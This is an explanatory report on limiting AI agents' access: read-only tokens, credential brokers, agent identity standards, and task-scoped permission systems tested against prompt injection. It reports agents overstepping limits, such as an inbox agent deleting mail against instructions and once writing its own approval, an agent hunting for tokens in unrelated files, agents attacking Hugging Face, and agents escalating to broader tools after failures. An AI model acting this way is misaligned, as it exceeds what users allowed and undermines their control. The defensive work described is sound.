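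Neither study tested a size cap on tool results, and Anthropic publishes no figures on whether its limits reduce leaks or how they affect an agent's success. The closest evidence concerns the length of the whole conversation. In one set of tool-using sessions, Wang and colleagues found that summaries by open-weight models kept up to about 90% of users' conditions when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long, but at most about 36% at 100,000. Smaller results may therefore help an agent retain its instructions if they shorten the conversation, but not if the agent still reads the entire inbox one page at a time.

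### A permission that doesn't include deletion

An instruction the model can see doesn't always prevent deletion. When Wang and colleagues repeated the condition in the user's first message after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. In one case it wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. Chen's agents broke no rules when he restored the rule after compaction, perhaps because each had to make only one decision, whereas the inbox agent had hundreds of chances to make a mistake.

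Yue wanted only suggestions, so read-only access would have been enough. With a read-only token, Google's servers would have refused every command to trash a message, regardless of what the summary contained or whether compaction or a leftover instruction to be proactive had caused the command. Gmail's "modify" permission would have been too broad, because it allows moving mail to the trash, which is what the commands in the screenshot did.

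Those commands used gogcli. Its January 2026 version requests full access to Gmail by default, but the user can choose read-only access at login. Yue didn't say in her posts which permission she gave the agent, but if it did delete her mail, it must have had more than read access. A later version can also request permission to read and send without changing the mailbox, and has a read-only flag for individual commands. The choice at login is stronger protection than the flag, because an agent that writes its own commands could leave the flag out.

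Limiting the number of calls would have been a weaker substitute. The January version of gogcli has a command that deletes every message matching a search, so a single call could remove thousands. A useful limit would have to count the messages deleted, and the agent could still delete some before reaching it.

Read-only access would have made the rest of the job less convenient. After approving the agent's suggestions, Yue would have had to delete the messages herself or log the agent in again with broader permissions.

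## Keeping credentials out of the agent's environment, 2026

A read-only token limits what an agent can do to a mailbox, but anyone who copies the token can still read the mail. Keychains and block lists don't fully solve this, because some program has to retrieve the secret to use it, and the agent can often run that program or read its memory. By 2026, some designers were more concerned with whether the agent needed to hold a secret at all than with where to store it.

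For most jobs, the agent doesn't need to hold credentials. An invoice agent, for example, needs the results of a mail search, and Google needs proof that the developer permits the search, but a separate program can supply that proof. This program, called a credential broker, runs outside the agent's reach and adds the secret to requests it approves.

### A request without a key

Suppose the agent wants one client's messages since 1 July. With a broker, the search goes through five steps:

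1. The agent sends the search to the broker without a mail token. It may have a token that identifies it to the broker, but Google would reject that one.
2. The broker checks which agent is asking. It can go by the agent's token, by a certificate, or by the connection itself if only one virtual machine can use it.
3. The broker compares the destination and the operation with its rules. For this agent, they might permit searches in Gmail and refuse sending and deletion.
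4. The broker obtains a short-lived access token, adds it to the request, and forwards the request to Google over its own encrypted connection.
5. Google returns the messages to the broker, which removes any credentials of its own from the response and passes the rest to the agent.

The broker must be able to read the request, so the agent's program either addresses it to the broker or accepts the broker's certificate in place of Google's. Responses rarely repeat the token, but some services have operations designed to return a secret, such as creating a new API key. A broker should refuse those operations.

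The broker should also run its checks on every request. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical support agent that looks up customer accounts. The agent's system checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker takes over a scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on the old approvals, and the attacker gets into account management and then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

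### Claude Cowork, a Git proxy and password managers

In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the laptop's keychain, and the virtual machine that runs the agent's code gets a separate token for the session. Anthropic describes this token as "scoped-down", meaning it permits less than the user's login. Revoking the token doesn't log the user out.

The virtual machine therefore does hold a credential, but only a weak, temporary token. The proxy that Anthropic added after the approved-domain flaw accepts only this token, but code that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine might get around the proxy. The keychain is outside the virtual machine and would be harder to reach.

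The session token doesn't give access to the developer's mailbox. If she adds a local MCP server for mail, that server runs on the laptop and holds the mail token, and code in the virtual machine can't read the server's files. The server acts partly as a broker, since the model requests a search and the server adds the token. If the agent has an unsandboxed shell on the laptop, the server protects the token much less, because the agent can use the shell to open the configuration file that contains it.

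Anthropic built something closer to a full broker for the cloud version of Claude Code, described in its October 2025 announcement on sandboxing. The agent works on a copy of the user's repository on a remote machine, where Git logs in to a proxy with a limited, purpose-made credential. The proxy checks the credential and the content of the operation, such as whether the agent is pushing to the branch set for the session. It adds the real GitHub token only after these checks pass. Because the proxy checks the Git operation itself, it can refuse a push to the main branch even if the GitHub token would allow one.

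Many websites have a login page but no interface for programs. On these sites, a password manager can act as the broker by filling in the login, ideally after the user approves, so the model never receives the password. It should check the site's address first, as it does for people, because a page that imitates a bank's login form may fool the agent.

Filling in a password without showing it to the agent protects the password but not the logged-in session. After login, the browser holds a cookie that keeps the account open. The agent controls the browser, so it can take any action for which the site does not ask for the password again. It could also copy the cookie if it had access to the browser's files. If the agent can run its own scripts on the login page, it may also be able to read the password from the form.

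### Lifetime, permission and visibility

A credential can expire soon, permit little, or be hidden from the agent, and a design can have one of these properties without the others. People often call a credential "safe" because it has any one of them. Suppose an outsider's email misleads the invoice agent, which can also send data out.

| How the agent gets into her Gmail | Can the outsider obtain the token? | How long would a copy work? | What can the misled agent do in the mailbox? |
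|---|---|---|---|
| It holds a permanent token to read, send and trash | Yes | Until she revokes it | Read, send and trash anything |
| It holds a one-hour token to read, send and trash | Yes | Up to an hour | Read, send and trash anything |
| It holds a permanent read-only token | Yes | Until she revokes it | Read anything |
| A broker adds a permanent token to any Gmail request | No | No copy leaves the broker | Read, send and trash anything |
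| A broker adds a one-hour read-only token to requests for clients' mail | No | No copy leaves the broker | Read clients' mail |

A one-hour limit on a token does little against an outsider who is waiting for it. They can use the token from their own computer, where the caps in the developer's mail tool don't apply, and download 50 MB of mail in a few minutes. A short lifetime helps more with copies found later. For example, an expired token in a saved Claude Code transcript is useless to whoever finds it.

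In the fourth row, the broker hides a powerful token completely, but the agent can still empty the mailbox. A read-only permission prevents that but still lets the agent read password reset emails. The developer needs the broker, the read-only permission and a rule about which messages the agent may request.

Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends combining short-lived credentials with a broker in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. For each call, the broker verifies the agent, gets a credential for that call only and attaches it. If an agent must hold a token itself, he would tie the token to the machine or container that requested it, so that a copy is useless elsewhere.

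*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity from the American standards agency NIST, recommends a standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. With DPoP, the program also has a private key, which it uses to sign a short proof for each request. The service checks the proof against the key it linked to the token. A thief with only the token can't produce the proof, but a thief who also gets the private key can, so the key should be in hardware or some other place the agent can't copy it from.

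On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens. Most of its concerns are much older than agents. Its concern about agents is that people in a hurry give them permanent keys and leave those keys in configuration files, notes and logs.

### How brokers fail

If a hostile email causes the invoice agent to send a command to trash the inbox, a broker that adds credentials to any request will add the token, and Google will carry out the command. Thakker calls such a broker "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". Like Hardy's compiler, it has its own authority but no way to check whether a particular request should get it.

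The six agencies' guidance gives another hypothetical example of this problem, on a larger scale. A company gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every request. Hiding the keys wouldn't have helped, because the attack doesn't require a leaked key. The company needed a rule that stopped requests from that tool from triggering payments.

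If the broker adds the Gmail token to requests for any address the agent names, an attacker's server can receive the token. Each secret needs its own list of allowed hosts, and the broker must remove the secret if a host redirects the request elsewhere. Limiting the hosts may still not be enough to protect the secret, as Cowork's approved-domain flaw showed.

Some designs lose the benefit of a short-lived token by storing a refresh token beside it, as Claude Code does in its login file on Linux. A broker should keep the refresh token and never pass it to the agent.

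Another common shortcut is to use one credential for every agent behind the broker. Suppose the developer's invoice agent and coding agent use the same key to her cloud account, and a file disappears. The provider's log shows only the key, so she can't tell which agent deleted the file. She also can't revoke one agent's access without stopping the other. The broker can help by logging which agent made each request, but separate credentials are better where the service allows them, because the service can then set different limits for each.

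A broker may protect very little if it and the agent's shell both run under the developer's account. The shell can then probably read the broker's settings or run the command that fetches the secret, as it could with the keychain wrappers of 2025. Thakker's claim that a vault on the same host as the agent has only moved the secret seems too strong, since Cowork keeps the user's credentials on the same laptop as the agent's code but separates them with a virtual machine. A separate user account or a sandbox that blocks access to the broker's files and memory could also isolate the credentials, though less thoroughly.

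Many services still offer only a permanent key with broad access. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove who is using it and can't limit a caller to particular operations. A broker is especially useful with these services because it can enforce limits they lack. At PocketOS, for example, a broker could have held the hosting token and passed on only requests about web domains.

However, this would have worked only if the broker had the only copy of the credential, because the agent could have used a forgotten copy to bypass the broker. Agents do search for credentials. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026 found working credentials for the site and shared access information among themselves. A user who moves a key into a broker should also replace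 the key, so that old copies stop working.

The user can also bypass the broker by typing a password into the conversation. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server request more information from the user during a task. NIST warns that a server could request a password this way, and that the agent could then use it to impersonate the user. The MCP specification advises against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a user who wants the task finished may well enter a password anyway.

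A broker holds the secrets of every agent it serves, so a flaw in it can expose all of them, and the agents stop working when it fails. A freelancer with one monthly job may be better off spending an afternoon setting up a read-only token and a second mailbox than building a broker.

### Whose identity the agent uses

A broker can't apply different rules to different agents unless it can tell them apart. The service receiving the request also has to record who made it, and designers disagree about whether that should be the user, the agent or both.

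Most agents on personal computers act under the user's own identity, which is the simplest choice. Nobody has to create a separate account. The service already limits what the user can see, so the agent can't see more than she can. If an employee leaves and the company closes her account, her agent loses access the same day.

An agent that uses a developer's login can see everything she can, and the service can't tell its actions from hers. NIST objects that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove later who did something. If a payment went out under the developer's login, neither she nor her bank could prove whether she or the agent made it. The post treats giving an agent one's login as a form of password sharing, which security staff have warned against for decades.

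Michael Scott, security chief at Immuta, which sells data-access controls, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that an agent deserves less trust than the person using it, even with data that person is allowed to see. His reason is that the agent may use its access in a way nobody expected. For example, it might copy a whole customer database to test a script, which an employee with the same access has probably never thought of doing.

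Giving the agent its own identity solves both problems. The six agencies say developers should make each agent a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. They also want organisations to keep a register of agents and refuse any agent or key that isn't on it. The owner can then limit an agent to its job, find its actions in a log and shut it off without affecting anyone else.

Giving agents their own identities can also create security risks and extra work. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, warns of identities that outlive their agents and of unused credentials that an attacker could exploit. Somebody has to remove these, and they can accumulate faster than those of employees because agents are easier to create and copy. Kantara also describes "identity drift", where an agent gains abilities while its permissions stay the same.

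A more basic problem is that when several people share an agent that has only its own identity, anyone who can talk to it can use its access. The six agencies imagine an agent that installs security patches and can write almost anywhere on the company's computers. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, although the employee could not have deleted them himself.

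If each request carries both identities, the service can allow only what the agent and the person are both permitted to do. The service would then have refused to delete the logs, because the employee had no right to delete them. Thakker favours this arrangement when an agent does a task for one person. An agent that does a job for the whole business, such as sorting support tickets, can run under its own identity with access to little beyond what that job needs.

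NIST's August post also favours both, with the agent's identity bound to that of its user or operator. OAuth already does part of this, since a token usually records which application the user authorised. But that record may only show that Claude, for example, acted for the developer. It doesn't distinguish her invoice job from her coding job, or one session from another.

Combining the two identities restricts the agent less for the freelance developer than it would in a company. She has full rights to her own mailbox, so only the agent's permissions limit what it can do there. The main benefits for her are a clearer log and the option of revoking the agent's access separately. The second mailbox described earlier already gives her a rough version of both, because the agent has its own login there and its actions appear under that account.

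The guidance is still developing. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft from February, consists mostly of questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict when it starts. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST received about 650 responses, and more of the community wants to adapt existing standards than to replace them.

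NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 27 October 2026) sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have an identity distinct from its user's but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST concedes that current standards and products don't meet every principle, and it plans a practical guide with working examples.

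The February draft was about businesses, and NIST has since added consumers. Consumers are the harder case, because a bank or shop has no control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on credentials for agents that are tied to their users, but NIST describes this work as early. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords with agents until the secure method is also easy.

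The six agencies are more cautious about using agents now. They recommend credentials that expire when a job ends and fresh proof of identity before each privileged action. They also tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which, taken literally, would rule out most work in a real mailbox. Anthropic, which already sells such an agent, has not settled the identity question either and expects the answer to be a mix of approaches.

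Agents that delegate work complicate these arrangements. If the invoice agent starts a second agent to read attachments, the second needs access only to the attachments. Scott wants each agent to pass on only the access the next one needs, and only for that task. He also wants the log to trace access back to the original request, because an entry that names only a service account doesn't show who authorised it. A proposed standard called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry this information from one program to the next, and NIST lists it as still in development.

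Even a complete chain of identities doesn't show whether a request is appropriate. Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular action. When the invoice agent requests a client's message, the broker can establish that the developer started the agent, that the agent may read clients' mail and that Google is the right destination. The broker can't determine from this whether the agent is requesting the message for a reminder or because of an instruction in another email.

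## Fitting permissions to the task, research from 2025 to late 2026

Most of the limits described so far stay the same from one job to the next. If the freelance developer's agent drafts reminders on Monday and emails clients her new address on Tuesday, fixed settings let it read and send mail on both days. Someone who plants instructions in Monday's mail can then exploit the sending permission, which only Tuesday's job needs.

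*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives a similar example from coding. A user connects an agent to GitHub with an older type of token that covers every repository she can access. The agent then has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write to those repositories. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A narrower token would suit that job, but her next request, to fix a failing build, requires permission to change code.

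Since 2025, several research groups have tried to derive an agent's permissions from the task itself.

### Five levels of least privilege

Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should authorise each action separately instead of relying on broad trust granted at the start. A designer can narrow an agent's access at five levels, shown here for the invoice job.

| Level | What the rule limits | Example from the invoice job |
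|---|---|---|
| Tool | Which functions the agent has | Searching mail and saving drafts, but not sending or deleting |
| Call | Whether a particular request may go ahead now | Saving a draft only after finding an unpaid invoice |
| Argument | The values in the request | Drafts addressed only to clients |
| Returned data | How much of the result reaches the model | The text of a message without its attachments |
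| Delegation | What a second agent receives | One attachment to read, and no access to the mailbox |

Many products stop at the first level. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a 2026 audit of common agent frameworks, found that the audited frameworks limit which tools a model can use but by default don't authorise each call. An agent with a mail tool can therefore send mail to anyone.

A designer can also limit when a tool is available. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a plan that first adds up a total and then emails the result. During the first step the agent has only a calculator, so nothing it reads at that point can make it send mail. The paper also recommends that the model write the whole plan before it reads any outside text. This works less well for the invoice job, because the agent can't know which messages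 it needs until it has read some invoices.

For delegation, *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives an exact rule. A scope S = (R, A, D, X) lists the permitted resources R, actions A and classes of data D, and the forbidden combinations of actions X. When one agent delegates to another, the second agent's scope is

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The second agent gets only what both scopes permit, and every prohibition from either one still applies. If the invoice agent may read and draft, and its helper asks to read and send, the helper can only read. No agent in a chain can remove a restriction that an earlier one had.

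### Progent and a policy for each task

Conseca, a 2025 design by Tsai and Bagdasarian, uses a language model to write a security policy for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does the same but also checks later changes to the policy, as described in its May 2026 version.

In Progent, a model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any mail or files. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. A policy for the invoice job might look like this, in a slightly simplified form of Progent's notation:

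```
allow  list_folder   when path = "/home/anna/invoices"
allow  read_file     when path match "^/home/anna/invoices/[^/]+\.pdf$"
allow  search_mail   when sender in CLIENTS and days_back <= 90
allow  create_draft  when to in CLIENTS and attachments.length = 0
forbid delete_mail   when true
```

CLIENTS stands for a dozen addresses that the developer supplies, since a model can't infer them from her one-sentence request. She would put the last line in a general policy that applies to every task, because a task policy can't allow what a general policy forbids. She doesn't need a rule to block sending, because Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

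Ordinary code, not a model, checks each call against the policy, starting with the forbid rules. When the code blocks a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error. By default, it returns an error with the reason and an instruction to try other tools or arguments.

The policy can change as the agent learns more. When the model proposes a new policy, Progent tests whether it allows only calls that the old one allowed. If so, the change is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. Progent compares the policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together. Because the solver classifies the change, an email that influences the model's proposal can't get an expansion treated as a narrowing.

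Suppose the agent finds that only four of the twelve clients owe money. Progent can restrict drafts to those four without asking anyone. Adding a new address counts as an expansion, whether it belongs to one of those clients or to an attacker whose email requested the change. The solver doesn't distinguish between these two cases, so somebody still has to. Progent lets the user review expansions, refuse them all, accept them all, or set a different rule for each tool.

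### MiniScope and the smallest set of scopes

Google and Microsoft enforce OAuth scopes but not rules like Progent's, so *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) builds on the permissions that services already offer. It arranges tool calls in a hierarchy based on which scopes include others. For example, Gmail's modify scope permits everything readonly does and more, so a task that only reads mail should get readonly.

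Several sets of scopes can often cover the same task. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope then picks the set with the lowest cost using an integer program, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices. The paper objects that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one best answer.

Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send permissions carry different risks, and neither includes the other. Suppose the agent already has the details of an unpaid invoice and only has to get a reminder to the client. Mail.ReadWrite would let it save a draft for the developer to send, but also read and delete her mail. Mail.Send would let it send the reminder itself, but also write to anyone in her name. A table of risk scores can be used to choose between them, but the result depends on which risk the table's author judged to be worse.

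MiniScope also can't restrict access more narrowly than the available scopes allow. No Gmail scope is limited to certain senders, so even the smallest set of scopes for the invoice job gives the agent access to the whole mailbox.

### Rules about the route information takes

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set of actions the user's request requires. They admit that this set is often unknown in advance, and they don't try to compute it in their system, SEAgent.

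SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, in which fixed rules apply whatever the agent or its model decides. The people who set it up label each agent, tool and database with security attributes. SEAgent records how information passes between them, and its rules apply to the whole route the information takes instead of to single calls. Depending on the rule, it allows the last step of the route, blocks it or asks the user.

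For example, a rule could require the user's approval for any message the agent sends after reading mail from outsiders, and otherwise let it send freely. The agent could send Tuesday's change of address without asking if it took the clients' addresses from her contacts. On Monday, it would have to ask once it had opened clients' emails. The same fixed rule would set different permissions for the two jobs without a model having to write a new policy.

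The record carries over between rounds of conversation and between agents. This helps prevent confused-deputy problems, because an agent that has read hostile text can't avoid a rule by asking a second agent to act for it.

Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy and that an agent exceeds its task only when hostile input prompts it to. According to its owner, the PocketOS agent searched unrelated files for a token without any such prompting.

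### PAuth and the user's signed request

A scope that permits bank transfers can't express "transfer a quarter of whatever I owe". In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that finer scopes won't solve this, because the right amount may depend on a figure that another service supplies during the task. In their system, PAuth, the user signs her request, and each service derives the expected calls from the text of that request.

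Their example is a request to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000:

1. The agent passes the signed request to both banks.
2. A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary code extracts the part that determines the transfer: the recipient is the Citi card, the amount is the balance divided by four, and the balance must exceed $1,000.
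3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed record that also states where the figure came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches Citi's record.
5. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is over the limit, calculates $1,200 / 4 = $300 and makes the transfer.

If hostile text causes the agent to request a transfer of $301, or a transfer to a different recipient, Chase asks the user whether she wants that exact transfer. PAuth never refuses a call without asking her. If Chase's model repeatedly fails to produce a valid program, Chase treats every call as unauthorised and asks her to approve each one.

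PAuth works best when the request determines every value. The developer's reminders don't meet this condition, because the agent writes their text. PAuth represents model-written text as a placeholder that no actual value matches, so a mail service would ask her about every reminder. She wants to read them anyway, but for a job with hundreds of messages PAuth would save little work.

PAuth also depends on the services, each of which has to run a language model, read the user's request and check other services' signatures. Sharma and colleagues point out that services can adopt PAuth one at a time, but the others provide no such check. On a laptop, the developer could add it to local MCP servers, but not to Gmail.

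### Attack success before and after

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work in banking, Slack, travel booking, and an office with mail, calendars and cloud files. They hide an attacker's instructions in the results that tools return, then measure how often the agent carries out the attacker's task and how often it completes the user's.

Shi and colleagues also used ASB, a benchmark with ten scenarios and five attack templates. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

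| Benchmark | Model running the agent | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The large drops in the table come from GPT-4o, which was easy to mislead. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent prevented a similar share of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but there were far fewer of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models, and a current model would probably gain less from Progent in absolute terms.

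The solver also did not contribute to the 1.0% result. In the main tests, Progent accepted every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver's comparison of old and new policies never blocked anything. The first policy provided most of the protection, reducing the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 2.5% without any updates. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

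Shi and colleagues report that agents using Progent completed about as many of the users' tasks as they did without it. An older defence that only removes whole tools blocked more useful work and let more attacks through, because it doesn't check the arguments in tool calls. But on AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues let the agent use all non-sensitive read-only tools in every task, so the test provides little evidence about whether Progent can keep an agent from reading too much.

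Ji and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another benchmark of hidden instructions, and that SEAgent completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent. In their comparison, task completion fell by up to 34% with IsolateGPT, an earlier design that isolates applications from one another.

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues extended AgentDojo with online shopping and used 100 ordinary tasks, 44 of which need at least three tool calls. PAuth authorised all 100 without extra questions. The researchers also created 634 calls that deviated from the tasks, for instance by changing an amount or skipping a condition, and PAuth stopped every one to ask the user. The test did not measure whether users would then answer correctly. The tasks were also unambiguous, unlike requests such as "remind the ones who are late".

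### Agents that choose the stronger tool

Agents may use more access than they need even when no attacker is involved. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, the agent had three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege tools, any of which could do the job. For example, to answer a question about a calendar, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that can also open mail and files.

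The experimenters made low-privilege tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns to try again, switch tools or stop. The experimenters counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool while it still had an untried low-privilege one. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool was sufficient.

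Six of the 11 models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer versions have replaced several of these models, so the ranking is now less useful than the overall pattern.

Failures had a strong effect on tool choice. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in 5 scenarios, but moved to one in 13 scenarios after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. This count is strict, because some users would want the agent to try something stronger when two of three tools have just failed, though others would want it to ask.

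The scenarios are also clearer than real work. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that the reviewers discarded cases where it was unclear which tool had more privilege. An agent choosing between Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send would face such a case.

General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. After one type of safety training, Ministral-8B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer weaker tools helped until those tools began to fail. Training on the specific problem worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27% with little loss on general tests.

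Even after that training, the model made an over-privileged choice in more than a quarter of scenarios. A policy that withholds the broad tool prevents that choice, if whoever writes the policy recognises that the tool is unnecessary.

### A price on extra access

Parkinson and colleagues cite this study to support what they call elastic least privilege. An agent normally holds a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow more for a limited time, within a boundary its owner sets, by drawing on a budget that refills. The agent is shown how much of the budget each option would use, so it can compare a narrow tool with a broad one. A separate program issues the credentials and enforces the limits, regardless of the model's output.

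The price rises with the power of the permissions the agent has borrowed. As an illustration, reading might count as 1, writing as 3 and administration as 9. The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of that combination already present in the session, the multiplier is

s = 1 / (1 − φ).

One of the forbidden combinations is Willison's lethal trifecta, with its third part, external communication, widened to include any channel that can change something. The multiplier is 1.5 when one part is present and 3 when two are. The program refuses any permission that would add the remaining part. Each part counts until the session ends, even if the permission that introduced it has expired, because the text may still be in the model's conversation.

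When the invoice agent reads clients' mail, it has both untrusted input and sensitive data. Under the rule, it then can't have web access for the rest of the session, a restriction that would have stopped ShadowLeak. But saving a draft also changes something, so taken literally, the rule would forbid the invoice job. The owner would have to exempt drafts or use a separate session to write them.

This is a proposal, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well it would work. They note that a model has no built-in incentive to save its budget, so its designers would have to add one.

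### When the policy is too wide

A model can misjudge what a task needs. Shi and colleagues found that most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. They doubt that a person could have told the tools apart without knowing which to trust. When they wrote rules by hand with that knowledge, no attack succeeded.

Hostile text can also influence a policy if the model reads it before updating the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warned in March 2026 that Progent's updates might loosen its restrictions in this way. In the May version of the Progent paper, Shi and colleagues reply that the solver will detect any expansion of permissions, whatever led the model to propose it. They also have the model decide, before it sees the tool's result, whether an update is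 needed.

This answer is sound as long as someone reviews the expansions. If the user has chosen to accept them all, a misled model can still widen the policy. Refusing them all is safer, but then the invoice agent can't open a contract that is in another folder.

PAuth avoids the problem by giving no outside data to the model that interprets the request, but it requires the user to check the request carefully before signing it. For example, if the address for a report is in a contacts file, the agent can look it up and propose a new version of the request with the address highlighted. The user still has to notice if the address is wrong.

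### Harmful content in a permitted call

The invoice policy allows a draft to any client and doesn't restrict its text. A misled agent could therefore follow the policy and still put one client's unpaid bills in a reminder to another, or give a fraudster's bank details for payment. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent follows its plan exactly and emails a company report to the chief executive, but the report contains an attacker's text.

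A stricter policy could allow only a fixed template. That would suit a first reminder, but not a reply to a client who disputes the bill.

Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not address attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, or attacks on the agent's written answers. They suggest filtering what tools return as a separate defence. PAuth, by Sharma and colleagues, can check a value that a service has signed, such as a balance, but its design assumes that the service reports its own data accurately. If a client's invoice system reports a false amount, PAuth will use it.

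### Commands with no fixed list of operations

These policies work best when each tool does one thing and its arguments describe what it will do. A shell tool's only argument is the command, which can contain an entire program. A rule for read_file can check whether a path is inside a folder, but enforcing a rule for the shell requires working out which files the command will open, the same problem that arose with deny rules for credential files.

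*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents with shell access. CapScope uses the user's request to set an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before the model can see any repository text, and any helper agents must stay within that limit. A wrapper for shell commands recognises some programs that read or search files, such as grep and find. But a coding agent also has to run compilers and test scripts, and a script's name doesn't show what the script will do.

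Christodorescu and colleagues treat fitting permissions to the task as a problem of where to check the agent's actions. Rules about a browser agent's clicks and keystrokes would break whenever a page changed. They describe ceLLMate, which checks the resulting web requests instead, since a request to post a comment has a clear meaning whatever clicks produced it. For a shell, the equivalent is the kernel's record of which files a process opens and which connections it makes. A task policy could therefore set the folders and domains available to a sandbox at the start of each job, and the sandbox would enforce those limits.

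A user can add Progent to an existing agent by routing the agent's model and MCP traffic through a proxy, but the proxy can't control tools built into the agent. To control those, a developer has to change the agent's code.

### Refusals that lead to wider access

Every refusal delays the user. Parkinson and colleagues expect that people who are often asked for permission will grant broad permissions to keep working, as users of coding agents have tended to do with approval prompts. A task policy that is slightly too narrow could then protect the user less than a fixed setting.

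Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. They also tested an attack that exploits users' mistakes and report that Progent still blocked much of it. But their benchmark tasks are short and well defined. A developer who changes her mind halfway through a job may see more approval requests, and as she sees legitimate ones, she will come to expect the next to be legitimate too.

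When Progent refuses a tool call, it returns a standard error message with an instruction to try other tools. Yang and colleagues found that agents often try more powerful tools after a failure. Progent checks those attempts too, so they do little harm if the policy covers every tool. But if the agent has an unrestricted shell outside the policy, it may respond to a refused mail search by looking for the mail token on disk.

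Sharma and colleagues try to make the questions easier to answer. "Do you want to transfer $301 to this account?" lets the user notice a specific error, unlike a general request for permission to make transfers. Parkinson and colleagues would make repeated requests use up more of a budget, and combine them into a single question when it runs out. If the requests continue, the owner can approve a permanent increase in the baseline. She would need to find out why the agent kept asking, because a hostile message that it reads every morning could produce the same steady requests as a real change in her work.
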